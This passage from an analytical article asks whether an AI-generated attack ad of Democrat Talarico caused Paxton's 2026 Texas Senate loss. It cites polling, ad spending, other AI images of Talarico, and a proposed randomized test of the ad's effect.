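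The swing was large and went beyond Texas. Cobler noted that Trump had carried the state by nearly 14 points in 2024, and The Texas Tribune's *Live* (2026) reported that no Democrat had won a statewide election there since 1994. In 2026 Democrats also won control of the Texas House and the U.S. Senate.

Voters knew about Paxton's weaknesses long before September. In the Texas Politics Project's August poll, only 33% of registered voters and 60% of Republicans said that "honest and trustworthy" described him very or somewhat well. In the spring, before they knew anything about an AI Talarico, party leaders had predicted that Paxton's nomination could cost them the seat.

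The ads may also have been a response to the risk of losing rather than a cause of defeat. *Vikki Goodwin ousts longtime Texas Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick* (Serrano, 2026) described a race that became unexpectedly close in its final weeks, with Patrick attacking his opponent by name. Candidates who fear losing are more likely to take risks. AI attack ads would then appear more often in losing campaigns even if the ads had no effect or helped a little, and Paxton might have lost by more without his.

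With more than $500 million of advertising in the Senate race, a half-minute video was a tiny part of what Texans saw. They had also seen many other AI versions of Talarico. Tuquero found that in June Abbott had posted a picture of what appeared to be a female Talarico. Google's Gemini identified the picture as wholly or mostly made or edited with Google's AI. A voter who thought less of Talarico by November could have formed that opinion from any of these, or from his real remarks.

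To separate the ad's effect from that of the rest of the campaign, researchers would have had to show "King James" to a randomly chosen group of Texans, genuine clips of the same remarks to a second, and an unrelated ad to a third, then question all three again closer to the election. Comparing the first two groups would also have tested Kreps's advice that Paxton should rely on the quotes themselves.
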